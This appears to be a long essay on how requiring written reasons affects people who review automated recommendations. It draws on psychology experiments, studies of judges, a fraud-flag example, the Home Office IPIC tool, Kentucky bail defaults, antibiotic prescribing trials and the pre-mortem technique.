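Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared that kind of thinking with an appeal to fairness. In one experiment, people with firm views on capital punishment read new research about whether it deters murder. People tend to find such research more convincing when it agrees with them. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had gone the other way. Considering the opposite reduced the bias more than trying to be fair, both here and in a second experiment about impressions of personality. An appeal to fairness gives people a goal without a method, much as the word "Verify" did in Skitka's flight simulator. But the experiments tested a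 way of thinking, so they do not show that people need to write anything down.

Reviewing a machine's estimate is more like the task in Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer's *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which is called anchoring. Car experts who listed arguments against a suggested price were less influenced by it. A risk score or an automated valuation could also act as an anchor. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the counter-arguments were additive, which suggests that arguing against a number offsets its influence without removing it. If so, an expert who argues against a correct valuation may also move away from it.

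### How reasons can make a judgement worse

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices that were further from expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

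According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the likely explanation is that introspection draws attention to salient but irrelevant features. A student may find it easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to say why it tastes good, and then give the lumps too much weight. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people often form satisfactory preferences when they aren't asked to analyse their reasons, and that doing so can leave them less satisfied with what they choose. In *Thinking too much or too little?*, Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) re-examined how the effect arises by repeating the college-course choice with a modified procedure.

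All these tasks are about what people like. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016), a dissertation that reviews the research, concludes that deliberation usually helps with analytical decisions but can hurt aesthetic ones and choices between goods. Checking whether an invoice matches a payment is analytical, so the jam study is a weak argument against asking for reasons there. It is a better argument where reviewers rely on impressions they can't easily describe. An editor may sense that the tone of a machine-written condolence letter is wrong but approve it because they can't find a reason that sounds good enough to write down.

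Asking for too many reasons can also backfire, even if they are reasons against the judgement. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think one would have expected an outcome all along. The usual remedy is to think of ways events could have gone differently.

In a second experiment, 79 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged how likely one side was to win. Students who did not know the outcome gave an average probability of 48%. Others learned who had won and estimated what they would have expected without knowing. Their average for the actual winner was 58%. It was 54% if they first listed two ways the loser could have won, and 68% if they had to list ten.

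The students in the last group listed nearly nine ways on average. They had the most arguments against the actual outcome, yet they rated it more likely than any other group did. They also rated the listing as harder, and students who found it harder tended to think the actual outcome more likely (a correlation of 0.78). Sanna and colleagues conclude that people take the difficulty of finding alternatives as a sign that few exist. An earlier experiment with 56 students also found that asking for ten thoughts backfired. The case for asking for only two is weaker than it may look, because the drop from 58% to 54% could be due to chance.

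The same research group got similar results in later experiments. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, participants considering alternatives thought the known outcome more likely when they contracted their brow muscles, as people do when concentrating. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed four or twelve thoughts about a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election. Listing twelve increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. A review by Schwarz (2007), one of the original researchers, also cites work by Wänke and colleagues as evidence that bringing more reasons to mind often fails to strengthen a judgement. Support for this effect in hindsight comes mostly from one group and small samples of students, so the finding is a reason for caution but is not settled.

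When an expert looks hard for flaws in an output and finds none, that is some evidence that the output is sound. A caseworker who doesn't know how the risk score works will also find few flaws, but this shows only the limits of their knowledge. Requiring reviewers to list five ways the score could be wrong may therefore reassure those who have the least reason to be reassured. Writing long lists of causes in a pre-mortem could have the same effect.

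### Judges who wrote before they decided

Many legal scholars believe that writing disciplines judges, who sometimes discover that an opinion they had in mind "won't write". *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested this with serving judges in China. Of the experiments discussed here, it most resembles official review because professionals decided a case from a written file, though they had no machine recommendation to accept or reject.

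Liu's dissertation describes an earlier version of the study in detail. In September 2016, 145 judges attending training in Zhejiang Province read about a woman whom three men had robbed in her car. She chased their motorcycle to get her wallet back and hit it, killing one of the men. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter, and to set any sentence. Half of them also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe. A separate trial would deal with the bribery, so it should not have influenced this decision.

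Liu randomly assigned the judges to three procedures. Some went straight to the decision, with no time limit. Others had to write their reasons first, and the rest had to wait one minute before they could reach the decision page.

| Procedure | Average sentence, no bribe mentioned (years) | Average sentence, bribe mentioned (years) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
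| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The bribe added more than a year to the average sentence when judges decided directly, and about four months when they wrote down their reasons first. The difference between those two effects is the most important comparison, but it was only marginally significant, at the 10% level. Each of the two groups that decided directly had about 25 judges, and the difference between their conviction rates, 71% with the bribe and 56% without it, could also have been due to chance. Liu writes that the bias shrank but did not disappear.

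A second case makes the result more persuasive. The same judges sentenced a man who had stolen from his co-workers after his employer failed to pay him for three months. Half of them learned that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. This added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote reasons first. If writing had made judges milder, or less responsive to whatever they read, it should also have reduced this difference. Judges who wrote reasons seem to have discounted the fact that should not have counted in the first case while still giving weight to the relevant one here. That is closer to better discrimination than anything in the quiz experiments, although Liu could not measure accuracy because there is no correct sentence to compare against.

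Waiting for a minute reduced the difference in sentences about as much as writing did, and judges in both groups spent more time on the case than those who decided directly. So writing may help mainly by slowing people down. Enforced waiting would take less work and produce no paperwork, but a reviewer can wait without thinking about the case. Waiting also left the gap in conviction rates almost unchanged, at about 14 percentage points, whereas judges who wrote first convicted at rates of 57% with the bribe and 60% without it.

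In the bribery case, judges who wrote their reasons before deciding were 64% confident in their decisions on average, against 72% for those who decided directly. In the theft case, writing did not lower confidence. Liu suggests that writing leads to doubt only when it brings a first reaction into conflict with the law. Reviewers might therefore report feeling less sure of their decisions after an employer introduces a good justification requirement.

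Another experiment in the dissertation is more directly about when to ask. A poor man had hit someone with his motorcycle while taking his pregnant wife to hospital, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. All the judges both decided the case and wrote reasons, but in different orders. Of those who wrote first, 24 of 37 ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of 44 who gave their verdict first. The judges who gave their verdict first were also more confident, at 69% against 56%. Liu thinks that they used their reasons to convince themselves. (In a further experiment, telling judges that law students would discuss their anonymous decisions had no detectable effect, so merely having readers may not add much.)

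However, giving reasons before a verdict does not always make people less confident. In *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a study of jury procedures, 267 mock jurors read about a maid who sued her former employer for defamation. The study compared a plain verdict with two procedures in which jurors also gave support for both sides, either before or after the verdict. Confidence did not differ significantly between the procedures. This fits Koriat's finding that balanced reasons do little, although these jurors were lay people and the task was different. The study also aimed to test whether writing reduces racial bias, but it could not, because the plaintiff's race made no detectable difference to begin with.

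In his published article, Liu also tested what happens when judges delegate the writing, as many do to law clerks, and found that it reinforced their biases. A court in Shenzhen now has a language model do this work. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe judges who make an initial decision, receive the model's reasons for it, and revise those reasons into a final judgment. They argue that this may strengthen whatever the judge already believed, but their experiment with judges gave mixed evidence. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to fill in the reasons box runs a similar risk, and also skips the writing that might have helped.

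### A fraud flag that the reviewer has already accepted

Suppose an insurer's software flags a claim for a stolen laptop as probable fraud. It lists three reasons: the claimant took out the policy 19 days before the theft, has claimed once before, and sent a receipt from a shop whose name doesn't match the one on the bank statement. The reviewer accepts the flag and is then prompted to explain the decision in a text box.

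The reviewer will probably write something like "new policy, previous claim, receipt does not match payment". All of this is true and was already on the screen, so the reviewer can answer the question without looking at the file again. Koriat's volunteers gained nothing from writing reasons of this kind, and the reviewer now also has a decision to defend.

The answer may also leave out what persuaded the reviewer. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify decisions influenced by things they should have ignored. In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn that Liu describes, judges wrote their reasons after the verdict and did not mention the defendant's character, although it had influenced them. The insurer's reviewer could write the same text in the box even if they accepted the flag because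 of the claimant's neighbourhood.

Now suppose the box reads, "Give the strongest reason this flag is wrong." The reviewer has to think how an honest person could have produced the same three facts. People often insure a laptop when they buy it, so the reviewer checks the receipt and finds that the claimant bought the laptop on the day the policy began. A theft so soon afterwards is still unlucky, but the new policy no longer looks like preparation for fraud. The shop may also take payments under its parent company's name, which the reviewer can look up in a minute.

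The reviewer could also write "the claimant may just be unlucky, but the pattern is strong" and move on. Koriat's volunteers wrote similarly weak objections when they had to give one reason for their answer and one against it. The reviewer also gets the question only after accepting the flag. A few of Koriat's volunteers seem to have crossed out their first answer and switched, but their answers had no consequences. A reviewer is less likely to switch if reversing the decision takes a call to a supervisor. Asking for one reason at least avoids the trouble with long lists.

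Even a good innocent explanation doesn't prove that a flag is wrong, because a dishonest claimant can also insure a laptop on the day of purchase. Suppose 30 of every 100 flags are wrong. A reviewer who writes supporting reasons rejects six of those, along with four of the 70 correct flags, which gives a d′ of about 0.74. With the opposing question, the reviewer rejects 15 of the wrong flags. If d′ stays the same and only the threshold moves, the reviewer also rejects about 16 correct flags. The insurer would then clear nine more honest claims and 12 more fraudulent ones.

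If the reviewer rejects far fewer than 16 correct flags, the question has made the reviewer better at telling correct flags from incorrect ones. Koriat's correlations are a reason to expect at least some general increase in doubt. But his volunteers could search only their memories, while the insurer's reviewer can look up who owns the shop.

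## Requiring reasons for rejecting, for accepting, or for both

Suppose the insurer dropped its text box for accepted fraud flags and asked for an explanation only when a reviewer clears a flagged claim. A reviewer in a hurry could then avoid all writing by accepting every flag. Rules like this make one answer more work than the other, which alone can change how often people give each answer. They are easy to defend because a person who goes against a recommendation seems to owe a reason, and they require little writing because rejections are usually few.

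### What the extra effort does

A little algebra shows how. Let p be the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that an output is wrong. Let L be the cost to the reviewer of a missed error and M the cost of a false rejection. Explaining a rejection takes effort kR and explaining an acceptance takes effort kA, in the same units as the other costs. On average, accepting costs the reviewer pL + kA, and rejecting costs (1 − p)M + kR. Rejecting is the cheaper choice when

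p > (M + kR − kA) / (L + M)

The right-hand side is the rejection threshold, expressed as a probability. If each mistake carries a loss of 10 and the two explanations take equal effort, the threshold is 0.5. If only rejections need an explanation, and the effort of writing it counts as a loss of 2, the threshold rises to 0.6. If only acceptances need one, it falls to 0.4. These numbers are illustrative. Reviewers don't do this calculation, but they may behave roughly as if they did.

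The next table applies the three thresholds to 100 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. It assumes a reviewer who has reviewer A's d′ of 1.85 and estimates p as well as that d′ allows.

| Who must explain | Threshold | Wrong outputs rejected, of 10 | Correct outputs rejected, of 90 | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or everybody | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 92 |
| Only those who reject | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 92 |
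| Only those who accept | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 92 |

Accuracy is the same under all three rules, but the reviewer catches about 50% more errors when they must give reasons for accepting than when they must give reasons for rejecting.

L and M are the reviewer's own losses, and the reviewer may not bear much of the harm. The rule moves the threshold by (kR − kA)/(L + M), so it has little effect on a reviewer who would lose a lot from either mistake. If each mistake meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, the threshold would move only from 0.5 to 0.51. But if nobody traces missed errors back to the reviewer, L might be only 1. Having to spend 2 units of effort explaining a rejection would then push the threshold above 1, and the reviewer would never reject, even when certain that the output is wrong.

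The burden of explaining also affects whether looking at the output is worthwhile. Suppose one output in ten is wrong, accepting a wrong output loses the reviewer 10 points, and looking would reveal whether the output is wrong. A reviewer who accepts without looking loses 1 point on average, so looking is worthwhile if it takes effort equivalent to less than 1 point. Now suppose writing an explanation takes effort equivalent to 2 points. If only rejections need an explanation, a reviewer who looks will have to write one time in ten, so looking is worth only 0.8 points. If only acceptances need one, looking is worth 1.2 points, because the reviewer avoids writing one time in ten. A rejection-only rule should therefore lead reviewers to accept more outputs without looking, as well as raise their threshold for rejecting.

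If explaining a rejection takes as much effort as explaining an acceptance, kR and kA cancel out, and neither the threshold nor the value of looking changes. Requiring reasons for both can then help only if writing them makes the reviewer's estimate of p more accurate.

### Making people correct what they reject

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment close to the rejection-only case. They borrowed the idea from survey research, which has found that people give fewer of the answers that lead to follow-up questions. Each of the 2,784 crowdworkers checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. On every screen, they saw a figure for one year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and had to say whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and knew which were wrong.

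Half the participants could reject a figure just by marking it incorrect. The other half also had to type in the right one. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, because they had used the first three to test whether early impressions of the AI mattered. (These made no meaningful difference.)

People who had to type the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors and made fewer false rejections, as the algebra predicts. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% without the requirement, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). There was no difference in accuracy in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics, their attitudes to AI and the time they spent. The abstract makes the requirement sound more harmful than these results suggest, because it reports that the requirement reduced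 engagement and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions.

The regression isn't obviously better than the raw comparison, which is already fair because the requirement was assigned at random. The requirement may also have changed how long people spent. In either analysis, the requirement did not make people less accurate overall, but it is still a concern for an employer who cares mainly about missed errors.

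The raw results are even weak evidence of better discrimination. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so accuracy could rise only if the rate of false rejections fell by more than the rate of missed errors rose. One possible reason is that people had to supply a correction rather than a rationale. To find the right figure, a person has to go back to the table, and someone who finds nothing better there may realise that the AI was right. Someone asked for a rationale could have typed "this looks wrong" without checking the table. Checking could have helped with one correct figure, from BlackBerry's report, which looked wrong to most people and which only 21% handled correctly.

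Requiring a correction can also deter reviewers from rejecting an output when requiring a rationale would not. A reviewer may be able to explain that a figure includes the wrong subsidiaries without knowing what the total should be. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct those the first group rejects. Rejecting an output would then take the first group no extra work.

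The task was close to reviewing automated outputs, with a stated AI source, a yes-or-no decision and evidence on the same screen. But the session was short, with only ten tables, and Beck and colleagues point out that the burden may feel heavier as the work goes on. They also offered half the participants a chance at a 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth. In the algebra, an accuracy bonus increases the penalty for both kinds of mistake. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was too small or because people were already trying.

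Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex. Sceptical participants missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they rejected more correct figures. Some of their advantage probably came from the high share of wrong figures, since suspicion helps less when nearly every output is right.

### An immigration tool and a job-centre score

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The group asks what will stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

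Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International counts this as a second pressure to accept, but its effect on the decision is less clear. Being able to undo a mistaken rejection makes it less harmful, which by itself should make officials slightly more willing to reject. The clearer problem is that officials have less time to reverse a mistaken acceptance.

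The Home Office described the tool more modestly to the ICO, the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information. It said IPIC applies business rules that include or exclude records based on set conditions and then suggest "what the next immigration action to be considered could be". The purpose is to let staff spend their time on casework instead of searching for the next record.

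If that is how it works, an official who accepts a recommendation agrees only to consider an action, and someone must still decide whether to take it. A missed error might then cause an hour of unnecessary casework. Privacy International in effect replies that the stakes are higher. The training materials mention cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and "returns", meaning deportations. Both accounts could be true, since a tool that only makes suggestions can still be easier to agree with than to refuse. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) ask the regulator to assess how the Home Office processes personal data.

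The group bases its argument on the tool's design, not on how often officials reject the tool's recommendations. The design shows which decision takes extra work. Measuring how much that matters would require comparing rejection rates before and after the rule, or between offices with and without it, and checking which rejections were right.

Poland's job centres illustrate a different point, how a wrong decision affects the person who approves it. From 2014 to 2019 they used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, staff interviewed people at a computer, which scored each entry from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile and so what help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the system classified about a third of unemployed people as lacking "employment potential". This shut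 them out of most programmes, and they could not appeal.

An appeal is one of the few ways a clerk might discover a missed error. Without appeals, L may be close to zero for the clerk, however much the mistake harms the person being profiled. Even a minor chore attached to changing a profile could then stop clerks from doing it. A clerk who conducts the interview can also get a different profile without formally changing it, by entering an answer differently. An auditor who counted only formal changes would miss this.

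The Polish case does not isolate the effect of a justification rule, because many other aspects of the work could have discouraged staff from intervening. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, studied how frontline staff oversaw the algorithm. *How context matters* (2025) argues that earlier research on such oversight concentrated on people's cognitive limits. Policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology also affect what caseworkers do. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the government decided to abolish the scoring after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

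### Kentucky judges and the default of release

Kentucky has data on how often people departed from a default when they had to give reasons. After an arrest there, a court employee called a pretrial officer scores the defendant's risk and telephones a judge, who sets bail within a few minutes. Between 2011 and 2013, the score was based on 12 yes-or-no questions about, for example, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The judge heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

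From June 2011, a new law made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2024) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the default applied to 90% of cases, although judges had previously set no money bail in only 32%. Judges had to give a reason to depart from the default, but a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

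Judges departed from it constantly. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases and others almost never. Had they all followed it, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. (Those shares include people who got out by paying.)

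The algebra may explain why such a light burden had so little effect. Here the output is a recommendation to release someone, and it is wrong if the person then commits a crime or fails to appear in court. Kentucky's judges stand for election. Stevenson and Doleac describe a common belief that a judge risks losing votes if a released defendant commits a crime, while few voters notice when a harmless person stays in jail. Suppose a judge weighs a missed error at 20, a false rejection at 2 and the effort of saying "flight risk" at 0.5. The judge would overrule the default whenever the chance of a crime or missed court date exceeds about 9% without the rule, or about 11% with it.

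But the reform had some effect. Using a dataset of about 131,000 cases, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, which had no default, before and after the change. Decisions to set no money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points where the default applied, a relative increase of about 50%. A newer abstract of Albright's paper reports an increase of 30–40% for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

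Judges had received the same risk levels before the reform, so the default gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that the default gives judges political cover. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended release. In the example above, if cover reduced the loss from a missed error from 20 to 12, the threshold would rise from about 9% to about 14%, a bigger change than the effort of giving a reason produces.

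This explanation is plausible, but the requirement to give a reason took effect at the same time as the default. Albright's model assumes that judges care only about their reputations, so it leaves out the effort of explaining. Some of the increase could have come from judges who found it easier not to give a reason. The data can't separate the two explanations, though the effort of saying two words on the phone seems unlikely to account for most of the increase.

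Kentucky also has a stricter version of the rule for some drug cases. If a conviction may lead to presumptive probation, a judge who refuses release must document the reasons in a written order (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011). Comparing these cases with similar ones decided by phone might show how much the amount of writing matters. A bill before the Kentucky General Assembly (2015) would have required written findings for more bail decisions, with reasons specific to the defendant, so "flight risk" alone would not have been enough.

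Who reads the reasons may matter more than how long they are. A Kentucky bill planned as of September 2026 would make judges explain any sentence above or below the level the legislature recommends, partly to inform voters (WUKY, 2026). The requirement is the same for heavy and light sentences. But if voters are harder on leniency, explaining a light sentence to them is riskier for a judge, and the rule could push sentences up.

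Stevenson and Doleac make a related point about New Jersey, where jail populations fell steeply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. The governor appoints judges there, and both governors of the period championed reform. The states compared differ in many other ways, but the comparison fits the idea that the consequences of a mistake for the decision maker matter more than a small chore.

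### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The best evidence about the opposite arrangement comes from American clinics. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics cannot treat. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a large trial, starts from the possibility that doctors know the guidelines well and prescribe the drugs anyway. Most efforts to stop this prescribing have assumed that doctors don't know the guidelines.

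In that trial, which Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, doctors at some practices had to write a justification in the patient's record when they ordered an antibiotic for such a diagnosis, but they didn't have to explain a decision not to prescribe. The trial also tested emails comparing doctors' rates of inappropriate prescribing with those of the best performers, and suggestions of alternative treatments. The researchers randomly assigned whole practices, each of which could receive any combination of the three measures. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* gives the prescribing rates before and at the end of the trial.

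| Group | Inappropriate prescribing before | At the end | Extra fall relative to control (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 |

Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the justification group and by 11 in the control group. Requiring a justification in a text box therefore accounts for about seven points of the drop (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), which is a large effect for such a small intervention.

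*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot of the same measures, found no significant relationship between any of them and the prescribing rate, even though the rate for these diagnoses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. All the clinicians had completed an educational module and presumably knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. A clinic that had introduced the text box without a control group would have credited the box with the whole improvement. However, the pilot was small, so it could have missed a real effect.

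The improvement from the justification requirement faded after it ended. In the year after the researchers switched off the prompts, inappropriate prescribing in that group rose from about 6% to about 10%, while in the control group it fell from about 14% to about 12%. This is what one would expect if the requirement worked as a burden, because removing the box returns kA to zero and the threshold to its earlier level. If writing justifications had taught doctors something about when to prescribe, more of the improvement should have lasted.

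The justification may have burdened doctors with more than effort, because it also stayed in the patient's record, where a colleague could read it. A doctor who had signed a weak justification might feel more exposed if the prescription later caused harm, which would amount to a higher L. The emails required no writing but reduced prescribing by nearly as much, which suggests that this sort of social pressure matters. A 2026 review of trials in children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, also found more consistent reductions from accountability and feedback than from stand-alone digital tools.

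Doctors could have avoided the prompt by recording a diagnosis that does warrant antibiotics. The pilot is mildly reassuring because its researchers also counted prescriptions for sinusitis, sore throats and other respiratory complaints. The prescribing rate across all respiratory diagnoses, including those that do not call for antibiotics, fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, which relabelling alone could not have produced. The larger trial also tracked return visits within 30 days for possible bacterial infections. These visits help identify patients who should have received an antibiotic, the counterpart of false rejections.

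These doctors were ordering treatment themselves, not judging a machine's answer. The computer interrupted some of their orders, and a doctor who went ahead had to explain why. Still, going ahead with a questionable order is a lot like accepting a questionable output.

The rule was so effective because the prompt appeared only for diagnoses that did not call for antibiotics, so nearly every decision it discouraged was a mistake. That would be hard to copy in most review work. An employer who demanded a reason for every accepted output would mostly discourage correct decisions, because most outputs are right. The closer equivalent is to demand reasons only when something other than the reviewer flags the output as suspect. For example, a coding tool could let the programmer approve ordinary commands with one click but require a one-sentence reason before running a command that deletes files.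 This would work only as well as the test that identifies such commands, and with a poor test programmers would have to justify harmless ones.

### Asking for reasons either way

Requiring reasons for both decisions avoids favouring either, but it takes far more writing than requiring them only for rejections. In the example with 100 outputs, a rejection-only rule produces about four explanations, an acceptance-only rule about 93, and a two-sided rule 100. The lighter workload may explain why an organisation that wants some explanation on file asks only the reviewers who disagree with an output.

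The two explanations may also take different amounts of effort, even when the form is the same. The insurer's reviewer could accept a fraud flag by copying the three reasons on the screen, but clearing the claim required finding out when the claimant bought the laptop. If copying takes 0.5 units of effort and finding an objection takes 2, and each mistake again counts as a loss of 10, the threshold is 0.575, close to the 0.6 under the rejection-only rule. A two-sided requirement is therefore likely to favour acceptance whenever the machine supplies its own reasons. Hiding those reasons until the reviewer has written something would reduce the imbalance but withhold information the reviewer might need.

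Equal effort is not enough, because the writing must also improve the reviewer's estimate of p. The results from Liu's judges and Koriat's volunteers suggest that writing before the decision is more likely to do that than defending a choice already made.

Sampling would reduce the work of requiring reasons for both accepting and rejecting. The system could request reasons for a random tenth of outputs, before the reviewer decides and regardless of which way they are leaning. Neither decision would then make a request more likely, and a reviewer of 100 outputs would write ten explanations instead of 100. The main weakness is that reviewers may think carefully about those ten and accept the other 90 without much thought. An experiment could test for this by planting errors at the same rate in both groups and counting the missed errors and false rejections in each.

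## The pre-mortem and the experiments on it

Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, devised the pre-mortem for teams about to start a project. The leader announces that the plan has failed, and the team discusses only why. Nobody can answer that there is no good reason, as the insurer's reviewer still can when asked for the strongest reason a fraud flag is wrong. Almost all the research on pre-mortems is about plans, usually in a single session, so it resembles the review of automated outputs less than the research with Skitka's flight simulator or the tables of emissions figures does.

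### Klein's procedure

According to the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout that draws on Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, the exercise takes about an hour. The team must already know the plan. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees that the plan has failed completely and embarrassingly, so badly that the team members no longer speak to one another. The ball doesn't show why. Everyone then spends three minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of. They take turns reading out one item at a time until nobody has any left, while a facilitator copies the items onto a whiteboard. The team deals first with the two or three items that worry it most and schedules another meeting for the rest. It reviews the list every three or four months.

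Contractors at American nuclear sites follow a longer version. Their trade group, EFCOG, allows up to 20 minutes for the silent writing in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). It also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. EFCOG recommends holding the session early, because people feel less guilty about naming a risk before doing so would sound like criticism of a colleague's work.

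Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a session about software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting said during the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms wouldn't run properly on some laptops in the field, so users would wait hours for results they needed quickly. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it, and Klein says the project was highly successful. Klein is describing his own invention, but the story shows what he expects a pre-mortem to do. People in the room already knew about the problem and the solution but hadn't brought up either.

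The man who raised the problem thought the project was impractical without a workaround, but the team fixed the plan and went ahead. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, an admirer of the method. He guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan about to go ahead usually won't make people abandon it, and that they will more likely tweak it in ways everyone recognises as improvements.

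### Certainty, hindsight and permission to criticise

Klein's procedure combines certainty that the failure happened, a backward look in time, and social permission to criticise. A reviewer working alone would keep only some of these, so it matters which of them produces the effect.

The argument for treating failure as certain is that people who ask what might go wrong still assume the plan will succeed, which limits how hard they look for problems. If they take failure as given, they can't dismiss it as unlikely. A pre-mortem uses the hindsight bias that Sanna and colleagues tried to reduce, since causes that seemed remote should look more obvious once people take the failure as fact. The same bias could also make a weak cause look stronger than it is.

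Imagining an event as already past might have a separate benefit. *Creativity in Strategic Planning* (Rollier and Turner, 1992) describes an experiment by Bavelas in which people wrote an itinerary for a professor's six-week trip to Europe, having read either that the professor "will take" the trip or that the professor "took" it. Those who wrote about a past trip gave longer, more detailed and more sensible accounts. One explanation, from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, is that people can more easily picture at least one way a finished event could have happened, and that doing so reminds them of similar events they have experienced.

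A pre-mortem gives people social permission to voice doubts. In most meetings, the person who objects to the plan looks disloyal or slow, but a pre-mortem requires everyone to object, so the person with nothing on the list looks bad instead. McDermott (2023), writing on a blog of the American research organisation MITRE, recalls a class in which Klein showed the audience an agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, which turned out to be part of the lesson. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

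McDermott also remembers the pressure, in a pre-mortem with Klein some 20 years earlier, to say something insightful to prove that one belonged in the room. That pressure gets people talking, but it encourages them to suggest ingenious causes of failure as much as likely ones.

### Where the 30% comes from

Klein's 2007 article contains the most popular claim about the method. He writes that people are 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" if they imagine that the event has already happened. He credits a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and uses their term for this, prospective hindsight.

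Collins points out in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that Mitchell and her colleagues found a more modest effect. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results don't support the word "correctly". Someone who writes 13 reasons instead of 10 may have found three more real causes or padded the list.

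Mitchell and her colleagues also varied time and certainty separately. In their first experiment, the event's certainty strongly affected how people explained it, and whether it was in the past or the future made little difference. If that holds for plans, the crystal ball adds little, and a leader could say "this is going to fail, so tell me why" and expect much the same list.

The claim has continued to change. EFCOG's paper reports that "studies" found an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks, but it cites Klein's article, which cites only the one study.

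Rollier and Turner did test quality, although their scenarios described success. They recruited 64 people with an average of 20 years in business, mostly managers and professionals at one large company. Each played a vice president for strategic planning in two sessions, one about a software company and one about a disk drive maker. In one session, they read scenarios about the future and wrote what their company should do. In the other, they imagined that six years had passed and wrote how their company had achieved the success described.

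The planners wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking forward, a difference of about 11%. Two retired planning executives then rated every plan on 18 questions about whether it was comprehensive, credible and consistent, and the ratings did not differ significantly on any of them. The executives also gave points to each statement. Plans written looking back earned more points in total but no more per statement, so the planners had more ideas of about the same quality. They did not think of more conditions to monitor (2.5 against 2.6), the part of the task most like looking for risks.

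This experiment can't separate the effect of looking back from the effect of certainty, because the planners who looked back were also given the success as a fact. It does show how easily people ignore an instruction to imagine, since 20 of the 64 planners wrote nothing in the past tense when asked to look back. Those who used the past tense most wrote better plans when looking back, but they also wrote better plans when looking forward, so they may just have been more diligent.

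A planner can use extra ideas even if they are no better than the others. Extra objections of the same average quality help a reviewer less, because reviewers also think of objections to correct outputs.

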